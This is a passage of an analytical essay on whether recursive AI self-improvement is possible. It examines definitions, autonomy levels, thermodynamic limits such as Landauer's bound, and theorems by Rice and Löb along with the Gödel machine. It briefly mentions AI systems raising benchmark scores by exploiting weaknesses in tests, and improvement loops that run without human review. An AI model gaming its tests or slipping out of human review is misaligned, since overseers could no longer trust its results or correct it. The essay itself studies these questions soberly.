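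The widest boundary in common use includes a whole laboratory, with its staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, models recursive self-improvement in an entire research and development system instead of an isolated agent. Ord's "very inclusive" definition, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), covers this case, an AI that edits its own files, and an AI that builds a new system.

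Yampolskiy classifies a team of humans and AI as "indirect" RSI, but says its work isn't really self-improvement because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. This reason seems weak, since a laboratory can get better at research by buying a better microscope or keeping better notes, even if nobody in it becomes cleverer. But his usage does keep the question focused on software.

### What "better" means

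Speed on a fixed task is the easiest kind of improvement to measure. If two programs always give the same output, the faster one is better. Yampolskiy separates modest gains in efficiency from more fundamental ones, which change how the work grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a method that merges short sorted lists into longer ones takes about 20 million. Optimizing the code of the first method might double its speed, but switching to the second cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 25,000.

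A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, can cover more of what people want from an AI system, but a system can also raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the test. General ability is even harder to measure. Yampolskiy notes that a new version may gain in one field and lose in another, so it is hard to say that it is better overall. He proposes intelligence tests adapted for machines as an approximation. Zittrain adds that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and systems a few generations later could then be very different from earlier ones.

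The ability to improve is separate from all of these. Suppose the self-compiling compiler's first pass over its own code cuts the time for a job from 100 seconds to 80. An optimising compiler must preserve the behaviour of any program it rewrites, and its own behaviour is to turn one program into another. So the new version is faster but produces the same code as the old one, which means it is no better at optimising.

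Yampolskiy's three categories depend on this difference:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection, but they do the same thing as before.
- **Self-improvement** raises performance while the basic method stays the same. His examples include genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions, score them and keep the better ones. Early gains tend to be large and later ones smaller.
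- **Recursive self-improvement** makes each version better than the original at optimising the next, and the system may replace its whole approach several times.

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software in the last category, and Zhang and colleagues think that no deployed system has convincingly reached it since. But Yampolskiy's definition requires RSI to escape diminishing returns, so it excludes any system whose improvements don't compound. A program that became better at improving itself five times and then stopped would meet only half of his definition. It would still count as RSI if the term covers any process in which improvements raise the capacity for further ones.

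Han and colleagues express the difference between learning and recursion in two equations. Here x is what the robot can do, φ is the procedure that trains it, and D is the experience available in the current round, t:

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

In the first equation, U is the update that turns the robot's present ability into its next one. In the second, R revises the training procedure. If φ never changes, the robot can learn for years without any recursion. If it keeps dropping slippery objects, retraining its grip with data from those failures changes x. If the system also detects that its training data includes too few examples of slipping, and collects practice data differently from then on, it changes φ.

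A changed φ may be no better than the old one. In a September 2026 paper on "the last AI built by humans", Duan and colleagues therefore distinguish structural from effective recursion. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), recursion is structural if an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if the revision also leads to successors that an independent assessment finds better on a comparable budget.

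A fixed procedure can keep raising a program's score, so rising scores are not enough to show that recursion is effective. Gains can also shrink while the procedure improves, because later rounds may start with a program that has fewer easy faults left. Suppose an agent raises a program's score from 40 to 50 in one round and from 50 to 55 in the next. If the newer procedure can raise the original program's score from 40 to 60 on the same budget, it has improved despite the smaller gain in the second round.

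In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from identical starting points and on a matched budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this comparison a swap test. They argue that to show that improvements compound, researchers would have to repeat the test and find that the gains from each new procedure keep growing.

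### Who supplies the change, the test and the resources

A self-improving system needs a source of changes and some way of telling good ones from bad, and these often come from different places. In a genetic algorithm, random variation supplies the changes, but a programmer has usually written the fitness function, the rule that scores candidates and so determines which ones the algorithm keeps. The fitness function is then an external signal, meaning anything from outside a system that indicates which changes are better. Data, test results, the rules of a game, human judgement and survival can all be external signals.

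Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, make the source of the test central to their survey of 1,250 papers. They define self-improvement as a system's taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They then sort the work by what the system improves, which may be its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator, or AI research itself. They also sort it by who checks the changes:

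- In some systems a person reviews each change.
- In most, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results.
- In a few, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

They call the last arrangement a "closed loop", which is a little misleading because it only requires that no human reviews the changes. The loop could still use a test suite that somebody else wrote to select which changes to keep. A closed *training* loop, in which a model learns from its own outputs with no new data or feedback from outside, is much stricter.

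The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI). Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, including most of the work on autonomous research loops, in which AI systems propose hypotheses and run experiments on AI itself.

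This division does not match Yampolskiy's. Suppose an agent repeatedly improves the procedure by which it improves itself, and measures its progress on one fixed set of programming problems. That looks like RSI in Yampolskiy's sense, but the fixed problems would seem to make it bounded self-refinement in the survey's sense, however large the gains. People who agree on every fact about the agent can therefore disagree about whether anyone has achieved RSI.

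Duan and colleagues instead rank systems by how much of the work of improvement they do themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a scale from Level 1, where people still lead most of the development, to Level 5, where the system improves the way it improves itself. Bai and colleagues place their own robot work on the first three levels, which they describe as carrying out improvements, choosing a strategy for them, and acquiring the experience to learn from. The scale measures autonomy rather than success, so a system could take over all of these jobs and still do them badly.

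Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. That seems right if the handover happens job by job. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of the jobs in a laboratory: working out theory, writing code, building systems that run at full scale, finding new training data and checking the finished model for safety. An AI may soon do nearly all the coding, but it may be longer before one can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

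Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory or a faster processor as RSI, because almost any system works better with them. A system that bought more of the same memory would be no better at improving itself, but one that engineered a faster type of memory could qualify. This distinction between resources and ideas is less clear in practice, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, some of which may lead to better ideas.

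### Salvaggio's and Bentley's objections

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He starts from a remark in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In his view, self-improvement is only as good as the automatic judge someone has installed for a particular task. Mathematics and programming have good judges because a computer can check many of the answers. Companies train their models on such tasks, and the models get better at them. Salvaggio does not think this means the models are getting better at everything else that self-improvement would require.

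He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. A group of AI agents may not help much, because they are usually copies with the same training and add little variety. As evidence, he describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the questions from unpublished research papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The models could build the experimental set-up, but they used feedback poorly and did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

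The microphone comparison is a reasonable warning about a loop with no outside input. Most of the systems in the survey have tests, data or people to redirect them, and Salvaggio himself says that supplying enough diversity is not impossible. His objection is strongest when it concerns the quality of the input, since a loop may have an outside signal for code but no good one for choosing research questions. The experiment supports this for the models it tested. It does not show that a better judge of research questions would have to be human, or that nobody can automate one.

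Peter Bentley, professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving computer systems are decades old. Evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, both improve performance through feedback. But he says it is nonsense to think that an AI will "magically" start to generate better and better AIs. He argues that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

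Bentley's first point is a problem for anyone who thinks all self-improvement is impossible. His second is about the system's boundary, and amounts to requiring that training, hardware and testing all fall within the system's control. This requirement is fair for improvement that goes on indefinitely. Even Yudkowsky's original seed AI stops improving when it reaches the limits of its hardware, unless it can build more.

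The demand looks too strong for a shorter run of improvements. A student can learn to study more effectively, and use that skill to learn still better methods, without growing her own food. Similarly, a program might find a better search method and use it to find the next one on the same chips. Testing is harder to leave out, because without it nobody knows whether a change was an improvement. How much testing has to happen in the real world depends on the task. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a robot that grips well in simulation may still drop things in a kitchen.

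### Five cases

The same questions can be put to systems of very different sizes:

| Case | What changes | What stays fixed | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimising compiler compiles itself | Its own code, and so its speed | Its rules for optimising, and the code it produces from a given program | The programmers' original rules, a computer and electricity |
| A program tunes its own parameters | The values of its settings | The basic algorithm and the fitness function | The fitness function, any data it uses, and computing time |
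| An agent rewrites its scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory and code, sometimes including the code that proposes changes | The model's weights and usually the benchmark | The trained model, the test problems and computing time |
| A model trains a successor | The training method and the successor's weights | The first model's weights, and usually the tests and chips | Training data, test problems, chips and often human supervision |
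| A company's models write its code | Code, models and tools, and over the years staff and chips | In the short run, the people who set priorities and most of the hardware | Money, electricity, new chips, published research and customers |

The compiler and the self-tuning program both improve themselves, but neither necessarily gets better at improving itself. The compiler comes closest to working alone, since once it is running it needs only a computer and power, and no new information. The self-tuning program could become recursive if one of its settings controlled how it searched for better settings, and a better value for that setting sped up the rest of the search.

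For the agent, it matters which part of the scaffold it can change. An agent that writes itself a better tool for searching files has improved how it works, but its method of improving itself changes only when it rewrites the code for proposing and testing its own changes. *Dalek* (2026) describes the simplest design of this second sort, a system called STOP. Its "improver" is a program that uses a language model to make other programs score higher on some measure, and it then receives its own code to improve. The model's weights stay fixed. Whether such rewriting leads to better results is a separate, experimental question.

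A-Evolve-Training comes close to being a model that trains its successor. According to Live Science, the system tried different training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. The model's benchmark performance improved modestly. But the system was training a separate model, not building its own replacement. For the process to be recursive, the improved model would have to train the next one.

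Ord counts the company as recursive self-improvement, and Thickstun would recognise it as the kind that has gone on for years. For Yampolskiy, it is indirect self-improvement at most. The choice of boundary matters most in this case. If the self includes only the models, human judgement is an external signal that arrives every day. Counting the whole company makes that judgement internal, although the money and most of the chips still come from elsewhere.

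### Nothing from outside

In these cases, wherever the system's boundary is drawn, something outside it contributes to the improvement. The strictest definition of self-improvement would exclude all outside contributions, including new data, test results, human judgement and additional resources. This is the definition that resembles perpetual motion, and the conservation argument depends on it because its second premise is that a self-improving system receives nothing relevant from outside.

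Few proponents of RSI hold this definition. Ord's definition allows almost any contribution from people. Anthropic's, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette, requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". This rules out human designers but not data, electricity or laboratory equipment. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) use the term "human-seeded" for AI systems that help to redesign themselves, and make selection by feedback one of their criteria. In Han and colleagues' equations, the experience D is an input to both the robot's learning and the revision of its training procedure.

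The survey's open-ended RSI is closer to the strict definition because it has no fixed external standard. But a system can change its standards and still draw on new data and more computers. Yampolskiy leaves open whether RSI could happen in an isolated system or would need contact with the internet, people or other AI agents.

In an older theory of machines that build better machines, the parts also came from outside. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that, above a certain level of complexity, an automaton could construct others more complex than itself. He imagined the automaton in a large container, surrounded by a practically unlimited supply of floating elementary parts, and said there was "no question of producing matter out of nothing". Zhang and colleagues use his theory as a model for self-improving AI.

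A proof that a sealed program cannot improve would therefore not rule out most versions of RSI. To refute those, a critic would have to show that the data, tests and computing power that real systems receive are not enough, or that each round of improvement yields too little to sustain the next.

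## Does any law of physics forbid software from improving itself?

No known law of physics forbids software from improving itself. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which is one part of computing, and other laws limit how fast a computer of a given size can work. Lawrence and others have looked for stricter limits. Their attempts build on the established ones, which physicists worked out while trying to explain why an imaginary being could not break the second law of thermodynamics.

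### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

James Clerk Maxwell imagined the demon in 1867. A wall with a tiny door divides a box of gas into two halves at the same temperature. The molecules move at different speeds, and the temperature depends on their average energy. The demon watches them and opens the door only to let fast ones through to the right and slow ones through to the left. The right half warms up, the left half cools down, and a heat engine can run on the difference. If the demon needs almost no work to move the door, this is perpetual motion of the second kind.

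In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the gas to a single molecule, which makes the gain easy to calculate. The box's surroundings are at absolute temperature T.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. It finds out which half, and records "left" or "right" in its memory.
3. It connects the partition to a weight, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty half.
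4. The molecule takes in heat from the walls while it pushes. By the time it has the whole box to itself, it has done k_B T ln 2 of work.
5. The demon removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy at the scale of a molecule. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of k_B T/V. Integrating this pressure over volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the work done: k_B T times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 k_B T.

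Each cycle seems to turn heat from a single reservoir entirely into work. Szilard concluded that some step must produce enough entropy to prevent this, and for decades most physicists thought that step was the measurement. Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor, for example, argued that the demon needs light to see the molecule, and that using the light produces more entropy than the demon removes. Szilard's own paper is less clear. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2011) points out that most of Szilard's paper seems to attribute the entropy to the measurement, but the calculation at the end attributes it to resetting the memory.

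### Landauer's principle

After the fifth step the box is back in its starting state, but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". A demon with a finite memory must eventually clear it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, explained why clearing a memory takes energy.

Resetting a bit means that it ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or as 1, so two possible states become one. The laws that govern a computer's atoms never merge two states in this way. The difference between "it was 0" and "it was 1" must therefore survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms. If both values were equally likely, the bit's entropy falls by k_B ln 2, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T this takes an amount of heat

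Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

which is exactly the work that Szilard's engine gained.

Bennett completed the explanation by showing that the measurement can in principle be made without releasing heat. Copying the molecule's position x into a blank memory cell y is the instruction "add x to y". Subtracting x from y undoes it, so no two states merge. Bennett and others designed idealised mechanisms that carry out such steps with arbitrarily little heat if they run slowly enough. The demon therefore gains k_B T ln 2 of work when the molecule pushes the partition, and uses all of it to clear its memory.

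Experiments have confirmed Landauer's prediction, according to *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017). In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored one bit in the position of a microscopic bead, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to Landauer's limit of k_B T ln 2.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton object that the principle explains nothing. If the demon obeys the second law, no further principle is needed to stop it, and if it doesn't, no claim about information can stop it. Bennett grants that this objection has some merit, but thinks the principle is still useful because it shows which step must dissipate energy. Earman and Norton also describe a demon that seems never to erase anything. It runs one routine after finding the molecule on the left and another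 after finding it on the right, so each routine only has to reset the memory from one known state. Bennett answers that both routines end by returning to the same first instruction, and that this merging of two paths is itself an erasure. The dispute continues, and the references in *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) include a 2025 article whose title attributes the demon's failure to measurement, not erasure. The outcome hardly matters for self-improving software, because the complete cycle yields no free work on either account.

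### A price per bit

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Computers use far more. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that the chips used to train language models perform 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule, or 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Suppose each operation erases 16 bits, because it takes in two 16-bit numbers and outputs one. Landauer's minimum is then 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and the chip uses almost 90 million times as much.

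Their figure is an assumption applied to models released in 2023, and newer accelerators are more efficient. But a chip ten times more efficient would still use nearly nine million times the minimum energy. The number of erased bits is also uncertain, because a chip's circuits discard many intermediate results. If each operation erased 1,000 bits instead of 16, the original chip would still use about 1.4 million times the minimum.

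Even this minimum applies only to erasing information. Bennett showed that any deterministic program can be rewritten so that no step merges two states, as long as it keeps a copy of its input. This approach, called reversible computing, need not take much more time or memory than the original program, and on suitable hardware the heat per step could fall towards zero. Thermodynamics therefore sets no fixed minimum energy for computation itself, although in practice the heat approaches zero only as the computation slows towards a stop, and real hardware makes errors that take energy to correct.

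Erasing information requires energy, which a computer can keep drawing because it is an open system that takes in electricity and gives off heat. Conservation of energy means that the two must balance over time, but it does not determine how useful the computation is.

The earlier example of sorting a million items shows how a program can improve without violating conservation of energy. If each comparison uses a billionth of a joule, the slow method's 500 billion comparisons use 500 joules and the fast method's 20 million use 0.02. In both cases all the electricity ends up as heat. The fast method uses less electricity but doesn't create any energy.

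A program that discovered the fast method for itself would use energy in the search. If the search took a million joules, the program would save that much energy after about 2,000 sorts. The second law of thermodynamics does not forbid using energy to reduce later energy use.

The energy version of the conservation argument, the one in Yampolskiy's list, fails here. Lifting a given weight to a given height takes the same minimum work whatever machine does it, and a good machine is already close to that minimum. Sorting also has a physical minimum, but it is tiny. A program that overwrites the list with a sorted version erases the original order. For a million different items, recording that order takes about 18.5 million bits, and erasing that many bits takes at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The minimum is the same for both methods, so a program can reduce its energy use by a factor of 25,000 and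 still be far above it.

### Ceilings on computation

Other physical limits would apply even to a computer that erased nothing. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions Bremermann's limit, named after the mathematician Hans Bremermann, which caps the rate at which a given mass can process information. The limit follows from two equations. A mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light, and quantum mechanics associates an energy E with a frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing gives

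mc²/h

or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. A one-kilogram computer that processed 10¹⁶ bits per second would be slower by a factor of about 10³⁴. The speed of light also limits large computers, as reggieraye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, because signals take longer to cross them.

These limits cap the final level but don't forbid improvement up to it. The second law of thermodynamics, however, forbids perpetual motion outright. A machine that yielded even one joule of net work per cycle from a single heat reservoir would violate it, so an inventor cannot start with a feeble perpetual motion machine and improve it. Carnot's theorem, by contrast, limits the efficiency of heat engines. In the earlier example, no engine could get more than 400 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat, but an engineer whose engine got 40 could improve it up to tenfold.

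Computing has far more room than that. In the example with 16 erased bits, the energy per operation could halve 26 times before it reached Landauer's minimum. A self-improving system that designed its own chips, making each generation 20% more efficient than the last, would need about 100 generations to get there. It could not then continue in the same way, but each generation would have been a real improvement.

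Some writers claim that energy will stop AI much sooner. Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that present-day semiconductors use too much energy to build a superintelligence with. They call this a hard limit, but it depends on a technology that can change. *Energetics of the brain and AI* responds to a similar claim, that AI would need 40 more doublings in energy efficiency, by arguing that few AI developers think they must keep today's architectures.

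The human brain is a good reason to doubt that the limit is physical. It runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence needs no more than that. The brain may not be close to the physical minimum either. Lawrence (2026), in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, the slides for a talk, estimates that 10¹⁵ operations per second for a year would take at least about 100 joules under Landauer's principle. A brain uses about 6 × 10⁸ joules in a year, several million times as much. The estimate assumes that each operation erases one bit, and it is very rough because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Whether anyone can supply enough chips and power to keep improvement going is a separate, economic question.

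### The inaccessible game

Lawrence hopes to find a deeper principle than these. The technical paper behind his comparison, *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025), describes an abstract system of variables that evolves by fixed rules, with no players and no outside observer. It assumes the following:

- **A measure of information loss.** Three axioms from earlier work by Baez, Fritz and Leinster imply that the information a process loses is proportional to the drop in Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.
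- **Isolation.** Nobody outside can learn anything about the system. With some further requirements, Lawrence takes this to mean that the entropies of the individual variables always add up to the same total.
- **Relaxation.** The system moves in whatever way increases its overall entropy fastest while keeping that total fixed.
- **A restricted family of probability distributions.** Lawrence uses the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and many other common distributions, because it makes the mathematics manageable.

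Two coins are enough to show how the conservation rule works. Each coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so each has one bit of entropy, and the total is 2. If the coins always match, one bit describes the pair. The joint entropy H is then 1, and the remaining bit is correlation, which Lawrence calls multi-information and writes as I. If the coins are independent, H is 2 and I is 0. In both cases

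I + H = 2

and the game moves from the first case towards the second. Lawrence compares correlation to the energy stored in a compressed spring.

From these assumptions he derives equations of motion that combine a reversible part, like the swing of a pendulum, with an irreversible part, like friction. The equations resemble GENERIC, an established framework in physics for systems with both kinds of motion. He also argues that in very large systems, under certain conditions, conserving the sum of the separate entropies is equivalent to conserving energy.

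He can then derive Landauer's principle. Resetting a bit lowers its entropy, so other variables must gain the same amount. The reversible part of the motion can only move information to those variables, from which someone could in principle retrieve it. Erasing the information requires the irreversible part, and the link between entropy and energy means this releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. If the derivation is right, it gives a new foundation for a known bound but doesn't make the bound stricter.

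Lawrence acknowledges that he has not shown that the axioms require the exponential family, and that he doesn't know whether the resemblance to GENERIC extends to its full mathematical structure. When he checked a mass and spring, he found that one required property held only in a specially symmetric case. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* he says he is pretty sure he has made some clumsy mathematical errors. In the notes for a later talk, *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), he says that if the conservation rule is flawed, everything else he has done collapses.

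The original paper also left the game's starting state unexplained. The game should begin with all its entropy as correlation, so that H is 0. The two coins cannot start this way, because a pair of coins can never be less uncertain than either coin alone. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026) solves the problem by switching to von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum mechanics. Two entangled particles can be in a completely definite joint state while each one alone is completely uncertain.

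The argument in the main text of the 2025 paper does not extend to superintelligence, which the text never mentions. The quantity that stays constant is a sum of entropies, which does not measure capability. The game is also sealed, whereas a computer that trains a model takes in electricity and data, so applying a result about the game to such a computer would require a further argument.

Lawrence argues more directly in the MacKay talk that superintelligence violates four limits: nothing can learn infinitely fast, memory is finite, computation uses energy, and no process is perfectly efficient. Under the heading "The Recursive Self-Improvement Fallacy", he adds that a runaway process would need learning, memory, computation and erasure, all of which are limited.

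Statistics limits learning through the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum error for any unbiased estimate made from a given amount of data. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is at least 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 tosses it is at least half a point. A learner can reduce the error by collecting more data or choosing more informative experiments, so the bound allows any finite rate of learning that the data support.

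The other three limits also rule out only infinite or perfect performance. Lawrence is right that physics forbids a singularity in which a system's speed or memory grows without bound before a fixed date. But Thorstad uses the word for AI that surpasses human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, and none of the limits Lawrence lists rules that out. Human scientists have been improving their methods for centuries despite having finite memories, learning at a finite rate and wasting energy.

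### Learning per joule

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists five recent proposals for relating intelligence to energy more directly. In one of them, *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) derives lower limits on the energy that intelligent systems use. Takahashi and Hayashi's proposal shows especially clearly what such a limit depends on.

They measure how many new bits about its environment a system has stored after a period of learning, and divide by the energy it used. (They have a second measure, for how much control a system gains over its surroundings per joule.) The limit on learning follows in three steps:

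1. Under certain assumptions about the physics of the learner, the information it gains about its data cannot exceed the total entropy it produces, divided by k_B ln 2.
2. It cannot learn more about the environment than it learns about the data, since the data are its only source.
3. If the learner's own entropy is the same at the end of a cycle as at the beginning, all the entropy it produces leaves as heat. So it gains at most one bit for every k_B T ln 2 of heat.

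At 300 kelvin this comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

The third step depends on two accounting rules: the system has to reuse its memory, and the energy used to prepare any blank memory it receives has to be counted. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that without these rules there is no such limit. If the system is given a blank memory and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted, the system can copy information into it by Bennett's reversible method. It can then learn as many bits as the memory holds while giving off as little heat as one likes, though the copying has to be extremely slow.

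Real systems are far below the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts text better, which saves about 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens of test text. By their estimate, it also took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more to train, so the gain was roughly 0.1 bits per joule. This figure is only loosely comparable with the limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, because compressing text isn't quite the same as learning about an environment and the result depends on how much test text one chooses. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns in current AI training to algorithms and engineering, not to thermodynamics.

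Takahashi and Hayashi's ceiling limits how efficiently a system can learn, so a system that reached it could still learn more by using more energy. They don't offer their measure as a universal score for intelligence, and it can miss some kinds of improvement altogether. A program that works out a faster way to sort purely by reasoning may learn nothing new about its environment, and so score zero for learning.

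## Does mathematics forbid a program from producing a better program?

No known theorem forbids a program from producing a better one. But several theorems show that computation cannot increase certain exactly defined quantities. These theorems are the best support for the conservation argument, whose first premise is that no process can create whatever makes a system capable. Energy failed as a candidate for this quantity because a better program can do the same job with less energy. Information is a better candidate, since mathematicians can measure it in bits and prove that a sealed program cannot make much more of it.

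### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

The intuition behind the argument is older than most of the theorems. John von Neumann described it in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*:

1. If one machine can build another, it must in some way contain a complete description of the other machine.
2. It must also contain the machinery that reads the description and carries it out.
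3. So the builder is more complicated than what it builds, and every generation is simpler than the last.

Von Neumann found this plausible in a vague way, but living things contradict it. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complex. To find out what was wrong with the intuition, he designed a machine with three parts:

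- **A constructor** reads the description of any machine and builds that machine.
- **A copier** duplicates any description.
- **A controller** has the constructor build the machine, has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine, and releases it.

If the description is of these three parts, the machine builds a complete replica of itself. It uses the description once as instructions and once as a text to copy. The process isn't circular, because the description covers only the three parts and not itself.

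The constructor does not need built-in plans for every possible product. Given a longer description, it can build something larger and more complicated than itself. This refutes the intuition but does not explain where a longer description would come from. Von Neumann noted that random changes to the description would behave like mutations, which are usually fatal but are sometimes passed on.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, von Neumann claimed that there is a critical size for machines. Machines below it can only make simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine making others that are more complex and more capable. Binghamton University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stress that his real interest was how complex something must be before it can evolve, not self-copying, which even crystals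 manage. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch reported the idea in 1952 and added that such a machine, if it could learn, might make others better adapted to their surroundings.

Von Neumann never calculated the critical size, and he defined "complication" only loosely, as the potential to do things. His construction is a counterexample to the claim that a machine must be more complicated than its products, but it does not show that any particular machine will produce better machines.

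The same trick answers an objection in Yampolskiy's shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, which argues that a system would need all its memory to model itself, and that the model would have to include itself, and so on without end. A program can hold its own complete text without that regress. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s that Zhang and colleagues build on, guarantees that for any computable operation on programs, there is a program that carries out the operation on its own text. A program generally cannot predict its own behaviour faster than by running, but it doesn't need to, because it can edit a copy of itself and test the copy.

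### No general test for improvement

A program that rewrites itself has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose that a program H could do this. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, the contrary program runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

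Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none have. The reasoning applies to improvement. Suppose an old program solves some problems and a new one solves more. Take any program p and write a third program that runs p, ignores the result, and then behaves like the new program. If p stops, the third program is an improvement on the old one. If p never stops, the third program solves nothing. A test that correctly determined whether any program is an improvement would therefore also determine whether p stops, and Turing showed that no test can do this for every p.

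Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about all programs. A self-improving program does not need one, because it can reject every change it cannot check, even though it will reject many good ones. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure settles every mathematical question. Particular programs can still be proved correct, such as a sorting program that always returns a correctly sorted list. Yampolskiy himself concedes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the difficulty.

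The theorem also concerns what a program would do if it could run forever. It is easy to decide whether a program solves a thousand test problems within an hour, because we can run it for an hour and see. The result does not guarantee that the program will do well on other problems, but a change can improve a program even when nobody can be certain that it will.

A related theorem limits what a program can prove about a successor. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. Suppose a program accepts a successor only after proving that everything the successor will ever prove is true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the program has to prove that implication for every S, including 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent program can never approve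 such a successor in this way.

A program can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. It can also approve a change to one of its parts, such as a faster sorting routine, by proving that the new routine always returns the same lists as the old one. Yampolskiy lists another puzzle, the procrastination paradox, in which a program forever postpones a change because making it later would be just as good. The paradox seems to depend on delay having no downside, and a goal that even slightly favored acting sooner would break the tie.

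### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program that respects these limits. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which might be trying to factorise a large integer, and a second program that searches for proofs.
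2. It also starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its entire code (including the proof searcher), and a utility function that scores how well it is doing.
3. While the problem solver works, the searcher systematically tries out programs that generate proofs. It looks for a proof that switching to some specific new code now would bring more utility than carrying on with the old code.
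4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The new code can replace anything, including the proof searcher and the rule for accepting changes.

"Carrying on with the old code" includes continuing to search for an even better rewrite, so a change must be better than waiting as well as better than the status quo. This is why Schmidhuber claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, although the claim depends on how good the axioms and the utility function are.

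Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. As a result, a Gödel machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber accepts in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) that a speed-up will happen only if the machine can prove that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, and also that their own design for a self-improving program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. These results are compatible because the machine acts only in the cases that it can decide.

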